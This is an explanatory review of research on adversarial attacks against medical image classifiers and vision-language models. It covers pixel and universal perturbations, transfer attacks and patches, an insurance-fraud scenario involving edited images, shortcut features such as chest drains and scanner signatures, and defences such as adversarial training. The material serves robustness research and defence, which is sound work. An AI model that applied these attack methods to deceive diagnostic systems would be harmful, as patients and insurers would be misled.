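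Instead of adjusting pixels directly, a program can follow the gradient back through an image generator and adjust the generator's input numbers. In Pal and colleagues' work, these numbers represented the text description. Limiting pixel changes to one grey level ensures that a clearly visible nodule stays visible, but a search through a generator needs some other safeguard because it can change the anatomy. Bortsova and colleagues restricted their 2021 study to small pixel changes partly because it was hard to control which structures a generated edit would alter.

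### Whether any classifier could resist all small changes

Dai and Gifford proved that no classifier can resist every small change. Their theorem covers all possible images of *n* by *n* pixels with a finite number of brightness levels, and it assumes that the classifier gives each image exactly one label. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and no more than half of all possible images, so at most one class can be too large to qualify.

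For greyscale images and any positive number *c*, a fraction smaller than 2e^(−2c²) of the images in an interesting class keep their label under every possible change to 2 + *cn* pixels, by the theorem. With *n* = 224 and *c* = 1.63, this means that for more than 99% of the images in the class, some change to at most 367 of the 50,176 pixels (0.7%) moves the image into another class.

One of their examples is a classifier that adds up the brightness of all the pixels and answers according to whether the total is below half the maximum. If each pixel is either black or white, the number of white pixels averages 25,088 across all possible images, with a standard deviation of 112. About 95% of images are therefore within 224 white pixels of the boundary, so changing roughly that many pixels is enough to change the answer.

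The general proof treats two images as neighbours if they differ in one value. Any collection of images grows very quickly when all its neighbours are repeatedly added to it. A substantial share of a class therefore cannot lie far from the class's boundary, because repeatedly adding neighbours to that share would produce a collection that was larger than the class but still inside it.

The theorem implies much less about X-rays than its title suggests, because it counts all possible images equally and almost all of them look like static. A class called "pneumonia" may consist mostly of static that the classifier happens to label that way, and every real X-ray in it could belong to the robust 1%. The theorem also allows an edit to change a pixel from black to white, which a viewer might easily notice.

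Dai and Gifford give another bound for Euclidean distance. For 256-level greyscale images of this size, it is equivalent to changing every pixel by 5.7 grey levels, for the same 99% of images. The classifiers that Ma and colleagues tested failed on real images at changes of one grey level or less. The general bound therefore does not explain how fragile those classifiers were, and it does not rule out much more robust ones.

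The proof makes no assumption about how a classifier works, so it also applies to a person who labels images on a screen. Dai and Gifford assume that this person leaves static unlabelled, which makes the labelled images an interesting class. For most of those images, changing a small share of the pixels would then remove whatever the person recognised. Dai and Gifford compare such changes to line drawings, which alter few pixels but are plainly visible.

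The theorem places a boundary near most images for both the classifier and the clinician. They diverge only if an edit crosses the classifier's boundary but not the clinician's, and the theorem doesn't show whether the two boundaries lie in different places. A classifier that flips on the same small changes as a clinician would be consistent with it. The theorem also doesn't explain which small changes affect people, or why they differ from the ones that affect networks.

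### The early attacks on medical classifiers

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues were concerned with fraud. They imagined, for example, an insurer that pays for skin surgery only when a classifier confirms melanoma, and a doctor who edits the photographs to get that answer. They trained classifiers for the same three diseases that Ma and colleagues later studied, with accuracies of 87.6% to 94.9%. PGD lowered all three accuracies to 0%.

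Finlayson and colleagues also made edits using a separately trained network of the same design, then tested them on the original classifier. This method, called transfer, imitates an attacker who can't inspect the classifier. Accuracy fell to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin photographs. They called all their edits imperceptible to people, but described this as a qualitative judgement and reported no test with viewers.

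Another experiment placed conspicuous patches on the image. Patches designed by a search with access to the classifier reduced accuracy to below 1% for all three diseases. Control patches of the same scale, cut from real images that the classifier had scored very highly for the target class, left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%. Covering part of the image therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

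In the study by Ma and colleagues, edits reduced a classifier's accuracy on chest X-rays from 94% to 0%, but its AUROC on the unedited X-rays was only 0.61. High accuracy with such poor ranking suggests that most of the X-rays were healthy and that the classifier called nearly everything healthy. The edits did flip 94% of its answers, but the classifier had not been good at finding collapsed lungs before them. The chest X-ray classifier in the 2018 study had an AUROC of 0.937, so its fall to 0% accuracy is better evidence that a capable classifier can fail.

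Ma and colleagues also found that a program could easily detect edits made by four methods that change pixels directly. Detectors that used the network's internal values separated edited images from unedited ones with an AUROC above 0.98, and a detector trained on edits from one method recognised those from the others. However, none of the methods was designed to avoid detection, and Bortsova and colleagues warn that attackers who know about a defence can often get around it.

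Except for the patches, all these searches produced a new edit for each image. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, searched for one pattern that would change a classifier's answers on many images. They derived it from 1,800 training X-rays and added it to 540 others, half of them showing pneumonia. It flipped 81.7% of the answers of a classifier based on Inception V3, a widely used network design. Random noise of the same overall size flipped 2.4%. The pattern was stronger than the edits in the table above, at roughly five grey levels per pixel, and Hirano and colleagues described it as "almost imperceptible".

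The pattern's effect depended heavily on the network. On chest X-rays, a pattern made for Inception V3 flipped only about 10% of answers on average when applied to other network designs. Patterns made for the two VGG networks flipped about 50%, because those networks then gave nearly every X-ray the same answer, which changed about half of their original answers.

A similar effect appeared when Hirano and colleagues retrained the Inception V3 classifier on edited images as a defence. The flip rate of a newly made pattern fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but the retrained classifier called 92% of the edited pneumonia cases normal, while labelling all the edited healthy X-rays correctly.

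### What is particular to medical images

Hospitals take images in standard positions with standard exposure. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this helps an attacker, because the edit does not have to survive changes of angle and lighting, unlike an edit to a road sign seen from a moving car. They add that specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so a reviewer would find it hard to prove that an edit had caused a wrong answer on one.

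Many findings also occupy a small part of the image, while a network processes all of it. In the linear example, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels can contribute at most 100 × 0.01/255, or 0.004, to the shift of 1.97. To produce the whole shift within the patch, each pixel would have to change by nearly twice the full range from black to white. A real classifier may give more weight to the area of the finding, but most of an edit's effect can still come from areas that a radiologist has no reason to examine.

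Ma and colleagues suggest two further causes. Biological texture may make a network sensitive over wide areas, and networks built for everyday photographs may be larger than medical tasks need. As evidence for the second, they plotted how the training penalty changes around individual images and found much steeper slopes around medical ones. All their medical classifiers used ResNet-50, so the plots do not show whether the steeper slopes come from the size of the network or from differences between medical images and photographs.

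They also concluded that medical classifiers are easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs, which they say often require changes above 8/255. But that figure comes from edits that had to produce one chosen class, usually out of a thousand, while the medical edits only had to produce the wrong answer out of two.

The evidence on pretraining is better. Developers commonly begin with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and adapt it. Bortsova and colleagues tested how well edits made using one network transferred to a target classifier when the two shared pretraining, training images or design. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over two attacks (FGSM and PGD) and two network designs.

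| How the network used for the search compares with the target | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, target not pretrained | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pretrained, same design and training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neither pretrained, same design, other training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Neither pretrained, other design, same training images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
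| No edit, target pretrained | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design and training images | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, other design, same training images | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For all three kinds of image, edits made on one network worked less well on another if the two had different training images or designs. Pretraining both networks on ImageNet made the edits more effective on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, even when the designs differed, but less effective on lymph node tissue. Pretraining also improved accuracy most on retinal photographs, where it strengthened the edits most, and did not improve accuracy on lymph node tissue. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that two networks are more alike when both retain a lot from ImageNet. The link between accuracy gains and stronger edits is suggestive at best, because it rests on only three datasets.

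They are more doubtful than Ma and colleagues that medical classifiers are easy to attack. When they had no access to the target classifier, their edits became visible before becoming highly effective, and on chest X-rays even the edits in the table were faintly visible. The first authors judged visibility by eye on a subset of images, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

### Foundation and vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

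Pal and colleagues showed in 2026 that adversarial edits still work on recent classifiers. Studies of medical foundation models and vision-language models often test ordinary artefacts instead, such as blur, noise and compression. These artefacts are not chosen to fool the classifier, so a test with them estimates how well it will perform on poor images in a hospital. An adversarial search looks for the most damaging change within some limit. A classifier can pass one test and fail the other. The linear classifier, for example, barely responds to random noise, but its answer flips when the same amount of change is aligned with its weights.

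Foundation models make shared pretraining more common because many classifiers can use the same network with unchanged weights. The 2021 transfer results suggest that an edit made for one such classifier would often affect others, but those results come from older networks pretrained on ImageNet. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can calculate its gradients. An attacker targeting a commercial model available only through an online service would have to rely on transfer or on many queries.

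In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) added 40 kinds of artefact to medical images, including metal streaks in CT and uneven brightness in MRI. They set five levels of severity by structural similarity (SSIM), from 0.90–0.98 for the mildest to 0.50–0.59 for the most severe. Five vision-language models then answered questions about the images. Gemini-2.5-flash was the most accurate on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost the most accuracy when artefacts were added, 36.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini and the medical models lost fewer than 8 points each, and MedGemma lost 3.1.

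Results also varied by task. In visual grounding, where the model draws a box around a named structure, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%. Compression and random noise did the most damage. The models' caption scores hardly changed, but the researchers measured them with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference text. A caption that loses "no" before "pneumothorax" can keep most of its BLEU score even though its meaning is reversed.

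Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in grounding to LoRA, which adapts a model by training a small set of added weights. Grounding was the only language task for which they used LoRA, so those results can't show whether the method or the task caused the fall. Their tests on outlining structures in images are more informative because they adapted the same models in several ways. The overlap between predicted and true outlines fell by 0.048 with LoRA and by 0.025 when they retrained all the weights. The benchmark does not include readings by clinicians. At an SSIM near 0.5, an artefact may also hide a finding from a radiologist, in which case a changed answer would not mean that the model and the radiologist diverge.

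Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* by leaving the pixels unchanged. They showed four models brain MRI scans from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma (a tumour that starts in the brain) and half with a metastasis from cancer elsewhere. Tissue samples had confirmed every diagnosis. The models could answer with either diagnosis or "unsure". In separate tests, the researchers reversed the order of the slices and the order in which the question named the two diagnoses. The table gives the percentage of patients whose answer changed, for scans with contrast dye (T1) and for another standard type of scan (T2).

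| Model | Slices reversed, T1 | Slices reversed, T2 | Diagnoses swapped, T1 | Diagnoses swapped, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% | 14.4% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 11.1% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8% | 16.7% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9% | 48.9% | 59.1% | 67.8% |

MedGemma, the only medical model of the four, changed its answers most often, although the related models in the artefact benchmark were among the more stable. Every model was less accurate on T2 scans than on T1 scans and changed its answers more often on them. These changes may therefore be concentrated among patients for whom the model had little basis for its original answer. Conventional classifiers using outlines drawn by experts reached 78% to 79% accuracy on the T2 scans, so the scans did contain useful information.

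A model can also fail to change its answer when it should. Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, which should have led the models to answer "unsure". On the T1 scans, GPT-5.4 still named one of the two diagnoses for 26.7% of patients, and MedGemma did so for 76.1%.

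## Shortcut features and non-robust features

A shortcut feature predicts the label without being evidence of the disease. A feature is non-robust if a very small adversarial edit can turn it into evidence for another class. A predictive feature can have either property, both or neither.

| | Evidence of the disease | Shortcut feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | A mass | A chest drain, or a ruler next to a mole |
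| **Non-robust** | Fine texture that truly marks disease | A scanner's noise pattern |

Changing each pixel by one grey level will not hide a lung mass, which is evidence of cancer. It also won't hide a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let out trapped air when a lung has collapsed (pneumothorax). But the drain shows that someone has already found and treated the collapse, and it may still be in place after the lung has re-expanded.

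Fine texture, such as faint graininess where lung tissue has begun to scar, could be real evidence of disease and still be weak enough that a small edit to the image would cancel it. A scanner's noise pattern can be just as faint, but it only indicates which machine took the image.

The same feature can be classified differently depending on the task and the test. A chest drain is a shortcut for a classifier that should find untreated collapsed lungs, but it is the correct evidence for one that checks the position of tubes. A pattern that survives a change of one grey level per pixel may not survive a change of eight, so claims of robustness need to include the edit size.

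### How shortcuts arise

A classifier can learn a shortcut whenever an irrelevant property and the label occur together often enough in the training images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes the cause as a confounder, a factor that influences both the property and the label. A hospital can be a confounder because it affects how its X-rays look and how many of its patients have pneumonia. Müller and Berens also list scanner artefacts, imaging protocols and demographic imbalances, and *Beyond Classification* (2026) adds image borders and background texture.

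In one experiment, Müller and Berens used patient sex as the confounder for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. If effusion is more common among the men in a training set, a classifier can improve its score by recognising male anatomy. They found that classifiers' reliance on shortcuts depended on how strong the confounding was in the training data.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

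Based on the counts for the full datasets, about 75% of the diseased–healthy pairs behind this AUROC combine images from different hospitals. In 98% of those mixed pairs, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai, so anything that identifies the hospital will rank nearly all of them correctly. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals.

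Their pneumonia classifier, trained on images from both hospitals, had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. On images from a third source, in Indiana, its AUROC was 0.815, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.745 to 0.885) because there were only 39 pneumonia cases.

Zech and colleagues then varied the imbalance deliberately by drawing sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the classifier performed about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its AUROC rose on the training hospitals' images but not on Indiana's. This experiment is better evidence of a shortcut than the original comparison because the sets were designed to differ only in how common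 pneumonia was at each hospital. In the original data, different programs had labelled the two hospitals' reports, which may account for part of the gap between their pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%.

Doctors also leave marks in images, as when dermatologists draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion, which they often do before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved in Europe as a medical device on three sets of 130 lesions. The markings raised its melanoma scores for harmless moles, causing more false alarms, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019). Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings were more common among the melanomas in the training images.

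Rulers can have a similar effect. In a later study by the same group (abstract reprinted in Physician's Weekly), researchers superimposed scale bars on images of skin lesions. Four of the bars reduced the classifier's specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, but none significantly changed its sensitivity. At 0%, it called every harmless lesion a melanoma. Because the researchers added the bars to existing images, differences between patients cannot explain the result.

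Newer models can rely on medical equipment in the same way. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model classifying chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts it used most was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. People with such equipment are more likely to be ill, but the equipment does not show what is wrong with them.

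Other diseases can act as shortcuts. Patients with heart failure often have both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, so a classifier may raise its score for one finding because it has detected the other. A radiologist might also look for an enlarged heart after noticing fluid. The fluid becomes a shortcut when the classifier uses it instead of the heart's size, and then marks the heart as enlarged in patients who have fluid for some other reason.

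### Chest drains and scanners

A single label can cover patients who look very different on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups within a label. The label "pneumothorax" covers both treated patients, many of whom have a drain, and untreated patients, who need the diagnosis more urgently. In the study, a classifier had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

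This gap is only indirect evidence that the classifier used the drain. If every image in a group has a drain, the drain can't help the classifier rank one image above another. Patients with drains may also have had larger collapses, which are easier to see.

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a DenseNet classifier on CheXpert images selected so that 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of those without it did not. The classifier's AUROC was 0.995 on test images where all the patients with pneumothorax had drains and none of the others did. It was 0.226 when the patients without pneumothorax had the drains instead. In about 77% of pairs from this second set, the classifier ranked a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax above a patient with an untreated pneumothorax.

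Kina and Petersen attribute this to ordinary training, which favours scores that match how often each group has the disease. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients. Then 75% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, as do 25% of those without. If the lungs look equally compatible with disease and health, the score that best fits the training data is 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without. An image with a drain should score below 0.5 only if the rest of the image favours health by more than 3 to 1. These scores are accurate for the training set but wrong where drains and disease are not linked in the same way.

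The classifier had also learned real signs of disease. Kina and Petersen adjusted its scores separately for images with and without drains, as if both groups had the same rate of pneumothorax. After this adjustment, with no retraining, the AUROC was 0.73 on both kinds of test set. However, the adjustment requires knowing whether each new image contains a drain. The test set also had only 100 images, and the drain labels came from another classifier, with an AUROC of 0.84. Two medical foundation models performed better overall with their weights unchanged, but the one whose scores Kina and Petersen plotted was still overconfident on images with drains and underconfident on images without them.

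In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts inside MedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on large chest X-ray datasets, including CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They kept its image network fixed and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, to successive stages. Each probe predicts the disease from the network's internal values at that stage, so comparing the probes shows where the predictions become more confident.

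The final probe's AUROC for pneumothorax on the NIH's X-rays was 0.839 overall, 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. The gap was much smaller than in the 2019 research. At the first 13 stages, confidence was low and similar for all groups. After that, it rose most for images with pneumothorax, and it was higher for healthy images with drains than for healthy images without. Pedersen and colleagues take this late separation as a sign of a localised shortcut, because in earlier work artificial red squares had affected late layers and artificial noise early ones. But they measured confidence as the score's distance from 0.5, which does not show whether a drain moved a healthy image's score towards "yes" or "no".

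The scanner results are more suggestive. In PadChest, a Spanish dataset, 0.64% of training images from a Philips scanner showed pneumothorax, compared with 0.08% of those from an Imaging Dynamics scanner. The final probe's AUROC was 0.801 on test images from the Philips scanner, 0.852 on those from the other scanner, and 0.875 on all the test images combined. The combined AUROC can be higher than both others only if the probe did especially well on pairs of diseased and healthy images from different scanners. Based on the test counts, it must have ranked roughly 95% of those pairs correctly. In nearly all of them, the diseased image came from the Philips scanner, so the probe could have ranked them correctly by recognising the scanner alone.

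The probe may instead have picked up differences between the patients examined on the two machines. The test set also had only 82 cases of pneumothorax. Confidence on these images rose at an early stage, as the earlier work had found with artificial noise. But images from the Imaging Dynamics scanner also carry a letter "R" in the corner, which is a robust feature, unlike noise. Pedersen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the network used the letter or noise.

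They also found errors in the data. Three of the five images they inspected with a "no drain" label contained a drain, and one "chest X-ray" in PadChest showed a skull. Such errors make it harder to measure how much a classifier depends on a drain. All their final probes were also poorly calibrated despite high AUROC values, meaning that the scores did not match how often the disease was present.

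### The formal definition of a non-robust feature

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any calculation *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. The label *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if, for some positive number ρ,

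E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

E stands for the average over images and their labels. The product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive when the feature points to the correct class, so a useful feature points the right way on average. A useful feature is also robust if, for some positive number γ,

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ is any permitted edit, and the minimum is the value under the most harmful edit to each image. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition with ρ clearly above 0, but its average after the worst edits is below 0.

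For example, suppose *y* · *f*(*x*) averages 0.5 over a set of X-rays. If the worst permitted edit lowers it by 0.2 on every image, the average is still 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the worst edit lowers it by 0.9, the average becomes −0.4, so the feature is now correlated with the wrong class.

The definition does not mention disease, so it cannot identify a shortcut. It also applies to a calculation rather than an object in the image. A chest drain is robust in that people can still recognise it after a small edit, but a network's calculation for detecting drains may be much more fragile. An edit that no one can see might lead the network to treat an image as if the drain were absent.

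Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers learn both robust and non-robust features because ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels. In their account, adversarial edits succeed by reversing the non-robust features. They accept that edits may also work in other ways, and later researchers have disputed how much this account explains.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

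To test whether non-robust features alone can support a useful classifier, Ilyas and colleagues devised an experiment with everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated it on five medical datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised images. They worked through the same steps for each dataset:

1. They trained a network on the original images with their correct labels.
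2. For each training image that the network classified correctly, they chose a class at random and searched for an edit that made the network answer with that class. The edit could change each pixel by up to 4/255, or four grey levels.
3. They gave the edited image the chosen class as its new label.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the edited images and new labels.
5. They tested the new network on the original test images with the correct labels.

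After the third step, an image of healthy tissue might be labelled "tumour" while still looking healthy. The visible content no longer predicts the labels, so a network that learned only from visible signs should do no better than chance on the test images. Only the edits consistently match the new labels. If the new network does better than chance, the patterns in those edits must also help classify real, unedited images.

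On PathMNIST, which has nine classes of tissue seen under a microscope, the new network had a balanced accuracy of 59.24%, compared with about 11% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so common classes do not dominate it. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, the network reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did clearly better than guessing on the other three datasets.

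Ilyas and colleagues had reported a similar result on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Their network reached 63.3% accuracy after training on the relabelled images, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. Some of the 63.3% could come from edits that also slightly changed visible features, although later work they cite found this effect was small. They also ran a stricter version in which all images in a class received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled a cat. Relying on visible features would then give wrong answers on the original test photographs, but accuracy was still 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

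The medical experiment shows that the networks learned non-robust features that help them classify real images, but not whether those features are evidence of disease. MedMNIST's test images come from the same collections as its training images, so a scanner's noise pattern could predict the label in both, just as a real difference in tissue could. To distinguish the two, researchers need images in which the scanner and the disease are no longer linked, or other direct tests for shortcuts.

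The images were also only 32 × 32 pixels. If a chest X-ray covers 40 cm, each pixel averages over more than a centimetre of the chest, so the patterns that helped on PneumoniaMNIST cannot be the fine texture that a radiologist might examine on a full-size image. Larger images may contain other non-robust features. Mouton and colleagues used only one network design, WRN-16-8. They expect similar results from newer designs and larger images but did not test them. No clinicians took part, so the claim that the edited images would look unchanged to a specialist is an assumption.

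### The cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features by including edited images in its training. Mouton and colleagues used a version called TRADES, which minimises the sum of two penalties:

penalty = error on the unedited image + β × change in the output after the edit

The network has to classify the original image correctly and give nearly the same output after an adversarial edit. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the output stable, and Mouton and colleagues set it to 5. The training edits again changed each pixel by up to four grey levels.

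They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on unedited test images, adversarially edited ones, and images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and JPEG compression. The table gives balanced accuracy on PathMNIST and OctMNIST, a four-class set of retinal scans.

| Test images | PathMNIST, ordinary training | PathMNIST, adversarial training | OctMNIST, ordinary training | OctMNIST, adversarial training |
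|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.55% | 76.08% | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% | 27.72% | 60.90% |
| Adversarially edited | about 0% | 57.45% | about 0% | 59.00% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unedited images by 2 to 12 percentage points, and it improved accuracy on corrupted images for every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. On PathMNIST, it reduced accuracy by 12.5 points on unedited images and raised it by 20.9 points on corrupted ones. On corrupted OctMNIST images, the ordinary network's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

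Mouton and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on where a hospital will use the classifier. If new images will closely resemble the training images, the extra accuracy from non-robust features may be worth keeping. If image quality will vary, the adversarially trained network may make fewer errors. But the comparison may exaggerate this network's advantage, because the ordinary networks were not trained to handle these corruptions. Adding blurred and noisy images to ordinary training could have narrowed the gap. Artificial corruptions are also a limited substitute for X-rays from another hospital, which differ in patients, scanners and labels as well as quality.

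Adversarial training might not remove shortcuts. It penalises features that a small edit can reverse, and a chest drain or a ruler remains visible after such an edit. A network that stops using faint patterns might depend more on a drain, if the drain still predicts the label. It might also lose real evidence of disease that appears as a faint texture.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, had earlier found that the loss of accuracy on unedited images could be avoided. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert and on smaller sets of knee MRI and lung CT images. Standard adversarial training clearly reduced AUROC on the two smaller datasets, but less so on the X-rays. They then tried dual batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal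 values during training, and the dual version keeps separate settings for unedited and edited images. With this method, AUROC did not differ significantly between the adversarially trained and ordinary networks.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results. Han and colleagues had far more X-rays than the MedMNIST datasets contain, and their images were 256 pixels wide. Their training edits changed each pixel by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 1.3 grey levels), roughly a third of the limit in the later study. Dual batch normalisation also poses a practical problem because the network matches ordinary accuracy with its settings for unedited images but resists edits with its other settings, and a hospital would not know in advance which images someone had edited.

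The dual-normalisation network performed about as well as the ordinary one on 22,433 NIH X-rays not used in training. It was slightly worse for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and atelectasis.

Han and colleagues also asked six radiologists to rate saliency maps from the networks. These maps use the gradient to show which pixels would most affect the penalty if they changed slightly. The radiologists rated maps for 100 images of each type on a scale from 0 (no connection between the highlighted areas and the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous connection). The table gives the average ratings.

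| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The radiologists found the maps from ordinary networks almost useless for locating disease. Adversarial training improved them, but even the best average, 2.69 for chest X-rays, was below 3, the rating for a "definite partial correlation". In a further comparison, one radiologist rated chest X-ray maps from networks trained with random noise at 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 after adversarial training, so simply adding altered images to the training set does not explain most of the improvement.

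A map that highlights the diseased area makes it more plausible that the network uses signs of disease, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut elsewhere in the image. The low ratings for ordinary networks are also hard to interpret, because a noisy map could come from useful texture, scanner noise or the unstable gradient of a deep network. Han and colleagues did not test whether the better maps helped radiologists diagnose more accurately.

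## Whether a divergence shows that the model uses a shortcut

Suppose a classifier marks a chest X-ray as positive for pneumonia and an edit changes its answer to negative, while a radiologist reads both versions as pneumonia. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier relies on a shortcut feature. That conclusion takes five steps:

1. The edit left the diagnostic content of the image as it was.
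2. The classifier flipped.
3. Its answer therefore depended on something other than diagnostic content.
4. That something is a regularity the classifier learned from its training data, and it is not evidence of disease.
5. The classifier therefore uses a shortcut.

A divergence shows only that the classifier changed its label and the clinician did not, so separate evidence is needed to show that the classifier uses a shortcut. Even the change in label may mean little if the score was close to the threshold, and Dai and Gifford's theorem implies that, for any classifier, most possible images are a small change away from a different label.

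### Evidence of disease that clinicians cannot see

Researchers usually support the first step by showing that clinicians gave the same reading before and after the edit. This suggests that the edit preserved the signs those clinicians use, but an image may contain other evidence of disease. Suppose a faint texture around a tumour predicts the biopsy result, but radiologists cannot see it. An edit that smooths out the texture could change the prediction of a classifier that had learned it without changing any radiologist's reading. The divergence would then result from the classifier's use of real evidence.

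In a 2020 preprint of their mammogram study, Makino and colleagues suggested that neural networks detected microcalcifications partly from fine detail that radiologists did not use. They wrote that this detail might be spurious, or might be a new biomarker, a measurable sign of disease that radiologists had not yet recognised. Their experiment could not show which, because the networks would diverge from radiologists in the same way in either case.

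To tell a shortcut from a real sign of disease that radiologists miss, researchers need a reference standard that does not come from reading the image, such as a biopsy or what later happened to the patient. They can then check whether the signal predicts that result in patients from other hospitals and scanners. A panel of radiologists would be a poor substitute, since its members would all miss the same signal.

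A test can also miss a change in clinicians' readings if it is too small. For example, Pal and colleagues' figure of 95.9% unchanged interpretations appears to come from a single clinician.

### Reactions to an unfamiliar kind of image

A classifier may change its prediction because an edited image differs from everything in its training data. Blurring a mammogram, for example, removes fine detail but also produces a kind of image that was not in the training data. The classifier may then misclassify the image even if it relies on the same broad shapes as a radiologist and those shapes are still visible.

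In *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening* (2020), Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They tested the two mammogram classifiers that Makino and colleagues later used, one that handles all the views together and one that zooms in on suspicious regions. They blurred the images, kept only fine detail, or cut each image into 64 squares and shuffled them. For comparison, they added random noise with the same average Euclidean size as each change. The table gives the AUROC, with the values for noise calculated from the differences they report.

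| Change to the image | All-views classifier, changed images | All-views classifier, equal noise | Zooming classifier, changed images | Zooming classifier, equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Blurred | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Only fine detail kept | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Squares shuffled | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Blurring lowered the AUROC of the all-views classifier by 0.06, but random noise of the same size lowered it by 0.05, so this classifier may be sensitive to altered images in general rather than particularly dependent on fine detail. Blur impaired the zooming classifier much less than noise did. Shuffling the squares impaired both classifiers more than equal noise did, which suggests that they used the arrangement of the breast as well as local patterns.

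Oleszkiewicz and colleagues then retrained the zooming classifier on blurred mammograms and tested it on mammograms with the same blur. Performance still fell even though the classifier was now familiar with blurred images, so fine detail must have carried information that helped on new images. They argue that a mammogram classifier should be somewhat sensitive to blur because blurring can make microcalcifications invisible. A classifier whose answers never changed with blur could not be making full use of these specks. However, they analysed all cancers together and had no readings by radiologists, so they could not tell whether the same held for every kind of lesion.

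### Learned features or faults in one network

Even if the edit left all evidence of disease intact and the image was not unusual, a change in the classifier's output may not reveal a feature it learned from its data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial edits work by reversing non-robust features. If so, the change does reveal something the classifier learned. Critics replied that an edit can also exploit a fault in one trained network, which they call a bug.

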